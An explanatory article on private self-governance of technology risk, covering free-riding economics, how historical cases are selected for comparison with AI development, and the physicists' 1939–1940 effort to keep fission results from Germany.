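# Private self-governance of technology risk: historical cases and how they compare with AI development

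## What is private self-governance of a technology risk?

Private self-governance of a technology risk is an arrangement in which scientists or companies agree among themselves to limit a technology's dangers, with little government involvement. The two best-known cases involved scientists. In 1939 and 1940, a group of physicists tried to keep results on nuclear fission from reaching Germany, and in the mid-1970s, molecular biologists postponed certain experiments on recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms) until they could meet and agree on safety rules. Companies in the nuclear, chemical and DNA synthesis industries have made similar agreements. Writers on AI policy now study these cases to judge what AI companies might achieve through self-governance. They focus mostly on frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose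 AI models.

*Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (Loke, 2021) defines self-governance as private actors coordinating on issues that have no obvious connection with profit, with minimal involvement from governments and standards bodies. The definition comes from a 2013 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Stephen Maurer, a public policy scholar at Berkeley, and the economist Sebastian von Engelhardt.

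Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* describes how fishermen at Port Lincoln in Australia lowered their own catch limits for tuna and lobster, and made more money as a result. They had a direct financial motive to coordinate, since they needed fish to catch in later years. A company with a dangerous product has a less direct financial motive, because most of the people an accident would hurt are neither its customers nor its shareholders. It may still lose money eventually through lawsuits or new laws, so "no obvious connection" to profit can't mean no connection. Maurer (2017), in *The New Self-Governance*, writes of private rules that are only distantly related to profitability, which is the more workable reading. Self-governance therefore means that private actors coordinate, with little government involvement, to limit a harm that does not bear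 directly on their profit.

### Neighbouring arrangements

A single firm's policy is not yet self-governance, because the firm hasn't coordinated with anyone. But if competitors copy the policy, the result can be hard to distinguish from self-governance. After newspapers reported in the 1980s that tuna boats were killing dolphins, the canner StarKist announced that it would buy only tuna caught under a dolphin-safe standard. Its competitors Chicken of the Sea and Bumble Bee adopted identical policies almost at once, and Maurer notes that the three together had 84 percent of American canned tuna sales. Fishing fleets that wanted to sell to American canners then faced something close to an industry rule.

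A state can jail people who defy its regulations, while private coercion can only affect profits and losses. Maurer points out that this difference matters less for a company than for a person, since steady losses will close a firm as surely as a court order will.

In delegated regulation, a government lets a private body write or enforce rules but keeps final authority. For example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation supervised by a federal agency, sets rules for American stockbrokers and disciplines them. The medieval kings of France let the University of Paris decide which books to suppress, and according to Maurer's *Self-Governance in Science*, the university used its buying power to drive uncooperative publishers out of business. A self-regulatory organisation is a body that an industry runs and that can set rules for its members and discipline them.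 The term applies whether the body has powers delegated by a government or relies only on its members' agreement.

None of these borders is very firm. Loke concluded that "pure" self-governance, in which other actors play almost no part, is probably a mistaken idea, because governments tend to be in the background beforehand and to write the private rules into official ones afterwards. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, makes the related point that people argue as if the only options were strict outside control and leaving scientists alone, and so overlook the training, norms and professional habits that steer research every day. She would count all of these as governance. That is a fair point about how science works, but her definition is too broad for comparing cases, because a laboratory's culture can't be kept or broken the way an agreement can.

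### Harm to outsiders and free riding

Two separate problems make self-governance hard. One is the negative externality, which is harm to people outside the group that causes it. The other is free riding, which is benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any. Discussions of industry promises often confuse the two, and a small example with two firms helps to distinguish them.

Engelhardt and Maurer (2012), in *Industry Self-Governance and National Security*, start from two ways a disaster hurts the companies themselves. The firm whose product leads to the disaster faces legal liability, and the whole industry faces regulatory backlash, meaning heavy rules that legislators impose after a scandal. They mention genetically modified food, chemical plants, nuclear power and deep-water drilling as industries that have faced such backlash. It hits careful and careless firms alike, partly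 because regulators and consumers often can't tell them apart. One firm's caution therefore also protects its competitors.

Suppose two firms sell the same hazardous product. Each can spend 3 units of money on caution, and each firm that does so cuts both firms' expected losses by 2 units. If both are cautious, each saves 4, spends 3 and ends up 1 unit better off than if neither were. If only one is cautious, it saves 2, spends 3 and ends up 1 unit worse off, while its rival spends nothing and ends up 2 units better off.

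| | Firm B is cautious | Firm B is not cautious |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is cautious** | A: +1, B: +1 | A: −1, B: +2 |
| **Firm A is not cautious** | A: +2, B: −1 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If firm B is cautious, firm A gets 1 by being cautious too and 2 by being careless. If B is careless, A gets −1 by being cautious and 0 by being careless. Caution leaves A worse off by 1 whatever B does, because A pays the whole 3 and keeps only 2 of the 4 that its caution saves the pair. B reasons the same way, so both are careless and get 0 when they could each have had 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It doesn't require bad intentions, since two managers who both prefer the cautious outcome still don't reach it when each decides alone.

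Now suppose someone can charge a careless firm a penalty *p*. Carelessness then brings 2 − *p* against a cautious rival and −*p* against a careless one, while caution still brings 1 and −1. Caution is the better choice in both cases once *p* is greater than 1. The penalty only has to exceed the gap of 1 between the two choices, not the cost of caution. If inspectors catch one careless firm in five, the expected penalty is a fifth of the nominal one, so *p* has to exceed 5. The penalty also has to depend on conduct, because a charge that falls on both firms regardless of what they do lowers every figure in the table equally and leaves the choice unchanged.

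The calculation so far covers only the firms. Suppose each firm's caution also prevents 10 in expected harm to people outside the industry. The firms don't count this benefit, so its size doesn't affect their choices. The omission matters once caution becomes more expensive. If caution costs each firm 5, two cautious firms save only 4 each, so they would not sign even a perfectly enforced agreement. Yet each firm's caution would have prevented 14 in total harm: 2 for each firm and 10 for outsiders. An agreement with penalties can stop free riding within the group, but it addresses the externality only where the firms' interests happen to align with everyone else's.

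One remedy is to make firms pay for the harm they do, so that they count that harm in their decisions. In Engelhardt and Maurer's model, fear of backlash is never an adequate substitute for full legal liability and even makes matters worse, though this theoretical result depends on their assumptions. Liability also has limits for the largest risks, since a company can't pay out more than it owns. Sundaram similarly points out that no insurer, however rich, could settle claims after human extinction.

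### Two variations on the example

The example assumes that each firm's caution helps a little on its own. This may be false when the danger comes from an intelligent enemy. Engelhardt and Maurer cite the argument that a terrorist will go to whichever supplier has the lowest standard. A lone cautious firm would then achieve nothing, because the buyer it turns away would go to its rival. In the example, each firm would save 4 only if both were cautious. A firm that was cautious alone would get −3, and its careless rival would get 0.

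Agreement is still possible here because a firm no longer has an incentive to cheat when its rival is cautious. It gets 1 by being cautious too and 0 by defecting. Each firm still needs confidence that the other will go first or go along, but if it has that confidence, no penalty is needed. Whether an agreement needs penalties therefore depends on which of the two situations a real industry is in, and the people inside it may well disagree about that.

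Firms also usually face each other again, and each can threaten to drop its caution for good if the other cheats. Suppose a firm values next year's money at 90 percent of this year's. Keeping the bargain brings 1 every year, while cheating brings 2 every year until the rival finds out and 0 from then on. Cheating is then unprofitable if the rival discovers it within six years and profitable if it stays hidden for seven or more. The economist Carl Shapiro reached a similar conclusion about firms that earn a premium from consumers for high standards. As Maurer's *Self-Governance in Science* describes his model, enforcement works if customers discover cheating immediately, or if the premium is worth more over time than the one-off gain from cheating.

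### Who can impose the penalty?

The state is the obvious source of pressure on firms to govern themselves, even when it has imposed no rules. Political scientists call the prospect that government will impose rules if private actors do nothing the "shadow of hierarchy". Firms then restrain themselves in the hope of something milder than a statute. Engelhardt and Maurer report that before the 1990s the strongest private schemes generally had existing or threatened government control behind them. They also report that most empirical studies of the traditional schemes found little or no measurable effect on behaviour.

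Maurer is sceptical of the threat of government regulation for another reason. A government that cares enough to make the threat usually has firm views about the rules it wants, which leaves private actors little to decide. He adds that people promoting a private standard often exaggerated the threat for their own purposes. He also expects firms to stop working on their own rules once they are convinced that strong government rules will come whatever they do.

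Gatekeepers can enforce rules without the state. A gatekeeper is any actor that can admit or exclude others, such as a journal, an insurer or a large customer. Journal editors have an advantage because they are partly outside the research community and can keep to a rule when some researchers object. Among companies, the usual gatekeeper is an anchor firm (StarKist was one), which has enough influence in its market to set terms for its suppliers or rivals.

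Anchor firms have leverage because a supplier with expensive equipment and thin margins needs a steady volume of orders to survive. If an anchor firm takes its orders elsewhere, the supplier's cost per unit rises sharply, possibly enough to put it out of business, while the anchor firm is only inconvenienced. The anchor firms don't have to be unanimous. Maurer shows that once enough of them insist on a standard, the remaining buyers' demand is too small to cover the fixed costs of even one supplier that ignores it. In the tuna case, the number of dolphins killed in fishing fell from about 80,000 a year to 3,000 by 2007, though American diplomatic pressure and legislation helped.

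Maurer's essay *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2014) goes further and states that industry self-governance seems to work only when customers are big and suppliers have high fixed costs and thin margins. This looks too strong as a general rule. The best-studied examples behind his theory are coffee, tuna, fisheries, lumber, food and artificial DNA, and only artificial DNA involves a technology that could cause a catastrophe. In his own book, Maurer also treats the physicists' secrecy over fission as a success, although customers played no part in it.

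Private groups that impose penalties may violate antitrust law. In the Great Depression, the Fashion Originators' Guild of America, whose members made 60 percent of the quality women's wear sold in the United States, refused to supply retailers it considered unethical. At least 12,000 retailers complied, more than half of them under protest. The guild audited shops at random and held trials and appeals until the Supreme Court ruled that American antitrust law forbade such private tribunals. Maurer doubts that the decision outlawed private standards in general, and tens of thousands of them were in force by the late 1980s, but it remains unclear when a lawful standard becomes an unlawful boycott.

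Self-governance also requires someone to detect cheating. This can be the job of an external auditor, an outside party that checks whether a company's safety controls work as claimed. Auditors are tempted to collect the fee and check less, but the temptation weakens when someone who would suffer from a failure is watching them. Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing body, took its fees from manufacturers, but it existed because fire insurers demanded its certificates, so it had to keep the insurers' trust.

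### Four forms of restraint

The historical agreements restrained four kinds of conduct. The first was publication. The physicists of 1939 and 1940 withheld results, a natural step in dual-use research, where results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A scientist who withholds a result loses credit for the discovery if someone else publishes it first. Everyone can see a breach on the day of publication, but by then nobody can undo it.

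The molecular biologists observed a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to a kind of work. A laboratory that secretly continues the work is much harder to notice than a published paper. Companies that make DNA to order adopted a third form, customer screening, in which they check who is ordering and what the ordered sequence could do. The company pays for these checks, so a competitor that skips them can undercut its prices.

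Nuclear plant operators inspect one another. Inspection can detect violations, which the other three forms have no means of doing, though it does not restrain anyone directly. Inspectors from the same industry know what to look for. They also know that their own plants will be inspected in turn, and Maurer notes that companies could agree to overlook each other's failings.

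## How are past cases chosen and judged relevant to AI?

Nobody keeps an official list of self-governance cases, so anyone comparing them with AI must first decide which events count. Loke did this as a summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with dangers from advanced AI. Loke started with 20 leads from the internet, the academic literature and colleagues, and spent one to two hours reviewing each. Requests for suggestions on two online forums brought few answers. One reader proposed the campaign to keep nuclear weapons out of North Korea, but governments and international organisations had run most of it.

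### Scoring the 20 leads

Loke rated each lead high (5), moderate (3) or low (1) on three criteria that seemed to be important features of AI development:

- Private: scientists or companies led the effort, as the definition of self-governance requires.
- Negative externalities: the effort dealt with harm to third parties, such as a danger to public safety or national security.
- Involves technology: the effort concerned the development or governance of a technology, as opposed to a resource such as forests or food.

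The final score is a weighted average in which "private" and "involves technology" count double:

score = (2 × private + negative externalities + 2 × involves technology) ÷ 5

An effort with ratings of 5, 3 and 5 therefore gets (10 + 3 + 10) ÷ 5 = 4.6. The table applies the formula to that case and four others, all invented.

| Invented example | Private | Negative externalities | Involves technology | Score |
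|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories agree on rules for a moderately hazardous experiment | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4.6 |
| Manufacturers agree on a common plug | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4.2 |
| A government runs a safety programme for a dangerous technology | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.4 |
| Timber companies agree to protect forests | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.4 |
| An effort meets every criterion moderately | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

The government programme isn't self-governance, yet it scores higher than an effort that partly meets all three criteria. The plug manufacturers score even higher, although they aren't protecting anyone. This happens because averaging lets a high rating on one criterion offset the absence of another. A simple fix would be to discard every lead with a low rating on "private" or "negative externalities" and average only the rest.

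The scores are also coarse. The formula can produce only 11 values, so some of the 20 leads must tie. Moving "private" from moderate to high adds 0.8 to a score, so two careful readers who disagree by one step about the government's role could rank the same case quite differently. Loke used both the scores and intuition to conclude that the top seven cases were somewhat similar to AI development.

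Six of the seven went on to further analysis:

- the physicists' secrecy over fission in 1939 and 1940
- the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on terms for recombinant DNA research
- attempts by biology journals to restrict dual-use papers
- an attempt at self-governance by synthetic biologists, who design and build new biological systems
- the screening of orders by companies that make DNA
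- efforts by nanotechnology companies, which engineer materials at close to the scale of molecules

The seventh case, the creation of what Loke calls the "1962 Air Commerce Act", was dropped for lack of information. The date is almost certainly a mistake for 1926. President Calvin Coolidge signed the Act on May 20, 1926, according to *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's short biography of the Act's main author. People with commercial interests in flying had feared chaos from unregulated aircraft and uncertified pilots, and had pressed the government to set safety standards. The Act made the Department of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents. Because these businesses wanted the state to regulate them, the case would have fitted the "private" criterion poorly even with enough information.

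### Conflicting interests and complexity

Loke had planned to use two more criteria, but an hour's research on a case wasn't enough to judge either. One was "conflicting interests", meaning that the participants would have to spend different amounts of time and money and prefer different outcomes. The other was "complexity", meaning that the risks are uncertain and there is no clear consensus on solutions. Both affect how hard it is to reach an agreement. The three remaining criteria only identify the kind of effort, so an effort could score a full 5 even if it was easy.

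Unequal costs can prevent an agreement that would work if costs were equal. In the earlier example of two firms, each paid 3 for caution and saved 4 when both were cautious. If caution instead costs firm B 4.5, joint caution leaves A better off by 1 and B worse off by 0.5. The pair still gains, but B will refuse unless A pays it more than 0.5, which is awkward to arrange between competitors. AI developers may face the same difficulty, since a company about to overtake its rivals loses more from a pause in training than one that is already ahead.

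Complexity matters because the parties to an agreement need to know what they are promising. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) noted that planners could describe nuclear catastrophe in realistic detail, with warring states firing hundreds or thousands of weapons, but found that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the same detail and rigour. Companies that disagree about what the danger is will find it hard to agree on a test for it, or on a level of danger at which they would stop.

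Leaving out the two criteria may make history look too encouraging. People are more likely to attempt an agreement when their interests are close and the remedy is fairly clear, so easier problems are probably more likely to appear on any list of past efforts.

### Selections made for other purposes

MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) summarises a search for cases that concerned governments instead of private actors. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Jonah Sinick, who did the research, looked for cases that shared six features with the future arrival of AGI:

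1. The threat may appear at a somewhat unpredictable time.
2. The world will have little experience with it.
3. A good outcome may require difficult global coordination.
4. Preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
5. Policy-makers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem.
6. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

Sinick ruled out geomagnetic storms, the solar disturbances that can damage power grids, because the expected losses were too small. Even the highest estimate, $30 billion a year, comes to $1.5 trillion over 50 years, while the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans about $13 trillion. The financial crisis was a closer match, and Sinick took it as a small but significant reason to doubt that policy-makers would handle AI well, since the people in charge failed to prevent it even though a recession hurts most businesses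 and workers.

Climate change did badly in MIRI's assessment, partly because its harms fall mostly on poor people in poor countries and so give policy-makers little personal incentive to act. Loke would count the same fact in favour of a case, because "negative externalities" measures harm to outsiders. The two approaches don't contradict each other, because they address different questions. MIRI assumed that AGI would endanger policy-makers along with everyone else, and wanted to know whether they would respond to a danger to themselves. Loke wanted to know whether private actors would respond to a danger to others.

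MIRI listed recombinant DNA and molecular nanotechnology only as cases for possible later study. It said it couldn't yet draw confident conclusions about its main questions after so few investigations.

AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) is much closer to Loke's method. The research group wanted examples of people who had tackled a severe and complex problem decades ahead, without wide scientific concern or much feedback on whether their efforts were working. One researcher, Rick Korzekwa, spent about 30 minutes on each of 20 leads and rated them from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. The number of years in advance accounted for 20 of the 44 points of weight, and the lack of feedback for another 10. For comparison, he also rated two cases that others had already studied in depth. Leo Szilard, the physicist behind the campaign for fission secrecy, scored highest at 7.24.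 Asilomar scored 5.70, slightly below the preparations for the year 2000 computer bug at 5.76.

Ranking above Asilomar doesn't make the computer bug a better model for an agreement among AI companies. Cases scored higher for early action, and Korzekwa classed Asilomar as a response to a threat that already existed. Different weights would have changed the order.

Korzekwa also gave each case a low and a high estimate, meant to span the score he would probably reach after several hours of work. On average, the high estimate was 80 percent larger than the low one. More than half the cases had a high estimate above Szilard's best-guess score, and all but four had a low estimate below Asilomar's. Most of the ranking could therefore change with several more hours of reading. Loke spent two to four times as long on each case, which should make the scores more reliable, but relied on the same kind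 of judgment.

Vermeer did not use scoring to choose cases. He picked nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow from the way each had been governed. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for instance, had suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Vermeer also wanted technologies that differed from one another, and he compared them on security risk, dual use, the cost of entering the field and whether they involved physical assets that someone could control.

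He concluded that none of the four is a perfect analogue and that the best match depends on the kind of AI. Arrangements like those for nuclear technology might suit AI that poses grave risks, needs large resources and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. Genetic engineering is a better model for AI that is dangerous but widely accessible, and the internet for AI that poses little risk. Encryption is mostly a warning, because American export controls failed to stop cryptographic software from spreading.

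This method is good for checking comparisons that people already make but less good for finding neglected ones, and it would be unlikely to turn up something as obscure as DNA order screening. A whole technology is also a very large unit to compare. Vermeer says nuclear governance left little room for private parties, so the nuclear case as he defines it has little to do with self-governance, even though the physicists' secrecy in 1939 and 1940 is highly relevant to the subject.

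AI can also be grouped with other young industries, such as hydrogen fuel, the early internet and hydraulic fracturing, which extracts oil and gas by injecting fluid into rock. In all three, private bodies wrote important standards before governments had detailed rules, but commercial motives were strong. For example, by 2007 the hydrogen industry regarded the lack of a clear safety standard for pipelines as an obstacle to its growth, and engineers were already writing one. Such cases are better evidence of whether AI companies will agree on rules that help them sell AI than of whether they will agree on rules that would reduce their sales.

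*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and the web for works that focused on AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She left out works that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, or made no explicit recommendations for AI. Requiring recommendations suits a review of lessons, but it may exclude writers who studied the nuclear record and found nothing in it to recommend.

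Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even where the two fields differ. If a policy worked for nuclear weapons but would fail for AI, researchers can learn from finding out why. This is a fair reply to critics who dismiss every imperfect comparison. But if similarities and differences are both instructive, nearly any case will qualify, and a researcher with time for only six needs another way to choose them. The 43 works also don't represent 43 separate cases, because many of them discuss the same few events and institutions.

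### Drawing conclusions from six cases

Loke called the study's write-up unpolished, its findings not particularly insightful and its ratings "uncertain and highly subjective". Loke also questioned how far the results would generalise, because there were so few cases and many came from biotechnology. As a non-historian, Loke was wary of telling a story in chronological order and assuming that earlier events caused later ones.

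With only six cases, a feature can match the successes by chance. Loke judged two of the six efforts, fission secrecy and Asilomar, to be the most successful. There are 15 ways to pick two cases out of six, so a feature that occurred in two cases by chance would have a 1 in 15 probability, or about 7 percent, of occurring in exactly those two. That is above the 5 percent threshold that statisticians commonly use, so even a perfect match would not be statistically significant. If a researcher tries ten unrelated features of this kind, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is 1 − (14/15)¹⁰, or about 50 percent.

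The six cases probably shouldn't count as six independent ones. Four come from biology, and three of those (the journals, the synthetic biologists and the DNA companies) followed the 2001 anthrax attacks, when fear of bioterrorism was high and American officials were considering new rules. Those shared circumstances might explain anything the three efforts had in common.

Another problem is that Loke used the six cases to identify five factors that make self-governance more likely to occur, but an effort occurred in all six. If eminent scientists had supported every effort, for example, that would be informative only if such support was rarer in fields where nobody attempted self-governance. Finding out would require studying dangerous technologies whose developers never tried to restrain themselves. The six cases do allow a comparison between stronger and weaker efforts, but this provides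 evidence more about what makes efforts succeed than about how they begin.

The cases are also limited to those that left a record. Attempts that collapsed early and secret agreements that worked may have left none. Loke relied most on Maurer's *Self-Governance in Science*, so the list partly reflects Maurer's interests. Loke concluded that self-governance efforts are rare, mostly because powerful dual-use technologies are themselves rare and governments developed many of them. That explanation is plausible, but a search for promising examples can't measure how rare such efforts are.

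Researchers disagree on what counts as success. Loke ranks the work of Szilard and his fellow physicists among the two most successful efforts, while Hatz reports that Katja Grace, who studied Szilard in 2015, found at best limited or ambiguous success. They may differ partly because Grace was considering Szilard's wider attempt to prevent a nuclear catastrophe, of which secrecy was only one part. Vermeer writes that Asilomar is widely seen as a success, and notes that scientists observed the moratorium and then resumed their research under agreed rules. This shows that the scientists cooperated, but showing that the rules prevented an accident would require knowing what would have happened without them.

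A case's similarity to AI can also change over time. Loke published the study in April 2021 and chose its criteria to fit AI development at the time. Hatz noticed a similar shift in the nuclear literature, where early studies focused on the 1940s and later ones on arms control treaties and power plant regulation. She suggests that the most relevant analogy might change faster than researchers can study it.

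### The case for adding nuclear power and chemicals

Nuclear power and the chemical industry are not among the six, and they fit the criteria less well. A federal regulator was already supervising American nuclear operators when they created their inspection body after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so the effort was less private than Asilomar. A chemical industry trade association led Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes. The association's members stood to gain from a better reputation, so their motives were closer to profit.

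The nuclear and chemical industries are still worth including, because frontier developers are companies and most of the six cases concern scientists. A company that holds back gives up revenue and has to justify the loss to its investors, and of the six, only the DNA and nanotechnology cases involve that kind of loss. The two industries' programmes have also lasted for decades, long enough to see whether members keep their promises after the original alarm has faded. Loke acknowledged that looking for specific efforts had probably meant overlooking industries where self-governance developed gradually.

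Unlike fission secrecy and Asilomar, the chemical programme also offers a comparison group. Researchers have compared the toxic emissions of plants that took part in Responsible Care with those of similar plants that didn't. The comparison is imperfect, since companies that join a programme may differ from those that stay out, but it addresses harm directly. The contrast with the nuclear industry is useful too, because the chemical companies were numerous and varied, unlike the nuclear operators.

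## Did physicists succeed in keeping fission research from Germany?

Physicists in the United States tried twice to stop results on nuclear fission from reaching Germany through scientific journals. The first attempt failed in April 1939, when a French team decided to publish. The second, in 1940, kept several important American results unpublished, but by then Germany had an official uranium project. Historians still disagree about how much the withheld results would have helped that project.

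When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and a few new neutrons. If on average more than one of these splits another nucleus, the reaction grows with every round. If two do, the number of splits doubles each round, and about 80 rounds would split roughly a kilogram of uranium in an enormous explosion.

### The first attempt, 1939

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of Katja Grace's case study of Szilard, leaves open whether he meant to hide the idea or to interest the military in it, and concludes that the patent did neither. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian told Grace he thought Szilard wanted British officials to fund the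 research and never expected a patent to stop the Germans.

In 1935 Szilard suggested to the head of physics at Oxford a pact under which physicists would share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), a history based on the participants' letters and on interviews, reports that Britain's leading physicists were unimpressed. They thought Szilard's chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind, and they suspected he wanted patents for the money.

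News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men believed they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), who led a team in Paris and had once offered him the use of a particle accelerator (Joliot, 1937). Szilard warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs that would be especially dangerous in the hands of certain governments. But he also called his letter "merely a precaution" and promised to send a cable if the Americans decided to do anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, but didn't mention secrecy, so the French had good reason to think he would publish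 before them. No cable had come by mid-March, when the French reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had also just found that fission releases neutrons, and estimated that each fission released about two. On 15 March, as they finished their papers, German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. The physicists mailed the papers to the *Physical Review* the next day anyway. Three days later, Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to hold them back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to accept the majority's decision and asked the journal to wait.

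After the French note arrived, Fermi concluded that there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission releases, was still unpublished. He also argued that Joliot would have to stop publishing if the Americans kept withholding their results, because they could read his work while he couldn't read theirs. In the terms of the earlier two-firm example, this penalty depended on conduct, because anyone who published would lose access to everyone else's unpublished work. Fermi wasn't convinced, and they left the decision to George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, who took his time deciding.

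Szilard's friends used the delay to recruit supporters. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, cabled Hans Halban, a close friend who worked with Joliot. He proposed that authors still send their papers to journals, so that the date would establish who had made a discovery first, but that the journals delay printing until they were sure it would do no harm. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Weisskopf sent a similar cable to Patrick Blackett in Manchester, who promised his support, and Weart reports that the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A Washington group also studying neutrons from uranium agreed to withhold its future papers. Niels Bohr, visiting from Denmark, doubted that a bomb was feasible and that anyone could keep an important result from military experts, but he drafted a letter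 asking his institute to go along.

Only the French had not agreed. In early April Joliot and his colleagues cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work in February. Szilard explained that this work was harmless because the group had seen only delayed neutrons. The fragments of split uranium give these off seconds later, and they are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Joliot replied that he thought it best to publish now. Pegram then decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia papers went to print.

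Joliot explained his position to Szilard in a letter of 19 April. He agreed in principle with a pact, but it would have to cover every laboratory likely to study fission, and newspapers and journals had already described the energy that fission might release. He said these were his only reasons, but his team later remembered several more, which Weart collected. They feared that rivals would publish first and that they would then have trouble raising money to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also found it hard to believe in an unprecedented pact whose only visible promoters were two refugees only loosely attached to Columbia. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them.

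Joliot's condition, taken literally, was impossible to meet, because the laboratories likely to take up the question included German ones. But his doubt about the pact was reasonable given what he knew. He had received one tentative letter, a friendly note from Fermi that didn't mention secrecy, and a cable from someone outside Columbia. He didn't know how many people had already agreed.

### What the French papers set off

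On 7 April the French sent *Nature* their estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons, and the journal published it on 22 April. The true figure is about 2.5, so their estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. The Columbia estimate of about two had made one look barely possible.

The paper convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real prospect. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote about it to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and start his own experiments. The French work may also have helped prompt similar letters from Soviet physicists at about this time.

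MIRI says that Joliot's publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Weart makes the narrower claim that it prompted official support for research into nuclear energy in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. This is closer to what happened in 1939, when governments were paying to find out whether anything would work. Silence from Paris also seems unlikely to have kept German officials uninformed for long. German chemists had discovered fission and published it, and the two German warnings came independently of each other, so several people could evidently see what the new results meant. But few laboratories could do the neutron experiment, and even a few months' delay before a war might have been valuable.

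### The second attempt, 1940

Szilard wrote to Joliot again in July 1939. He thought nobody had yet published the really dangerous results, and hoped that physicists could later set up "a sort of second line of defense". After war began in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but physicists in the neutral United States kept publishing much as before.

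In October 1939 a letter from Szilard and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb, and the government formed a committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs. Szilard asked Briggs to do something about secrecy. He suggested extra pay for young physicists who held back papers, since they would be giving up a chance to build a reputation. The committee did almost nothing. At a meeting on 27 April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists could get together and censor themselves.

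Physicists were already withholding some of their research. In February Szilard had finished a paper with detailed calculations for a nuclear reactor and asked the *Physical Review* not to print it until further notice. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold a thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons, which was already in proof.

Anderson and Fermi obtained a more important result in the spring of 1940, when they measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. The kind of reactor they were planning needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split uranium more readily. The moderator must absorb very few neutrons itself, or the chain reaction dies out. Carbon seemed the only practical choice, and they found that it absorbed very few, so a reactor made of uranium and graphite (a form of carbon) might work. When Szilard suggested keeping the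 figure secret, Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram, who had given up on secrecy a year earlier, reconsidered and asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi complied.

In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium-238, the ordinary form of uranium, would turn by stages into a new fissionable element after absorbing neutrons. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying that an official effort was under way, and Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay publication.

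The *Physical Review* of 15 June then printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and produced neptunium, the first step in the sequence that Turner had predicted. They had been studying elements heavier than uranium and hadn't connected their work with fission, so they weren't defying anyone by publishing. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

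The protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who had discussed secrecy at length with Szilard. Breit had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, and around the beginning of June he argued for censorship at a meeting of its National Research Council. The council set up a committee on publications and put him in charge of a subcommittee on uranium. On his own initiative, Breit began writing to journal editors with a voluntary plan:

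1. An editor who received a paper related to fission would send it to Breit's committee before printing it.
2. The members would pass it around by mail and comment on it.
3. If they found it harmless, the journal could print it.
4. If they found it sensitive, they would show it only to a limited number of researchers.
5. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

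The editors agreed, and within a few weeks, Weart writes, the committee had complete control over what American physicists published on fission, without any government participation. Breit's system was still in place when Glenn Seaborg's group discovered plutonium in December 1940. The group sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details were not published until after the war (Inference, 2021).

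| Result | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fission releases neutrons | March 1939 | Published in *Nature* |
| Each fission releases three or four neutrons (an overestimate) | April 1939 | Published in *Nature* |
| Szilard's reactor calculations | February 1940 | Withheld |
| Carbon absorbs very few neutrons | Spring 1940 | Withheld |
| Turner's route from uranium-238 to a fissionable element | May 1940 | Withheld |
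| Neutrons turn uranium into neptunium | June 1940 | Published in the *Physical Review* |
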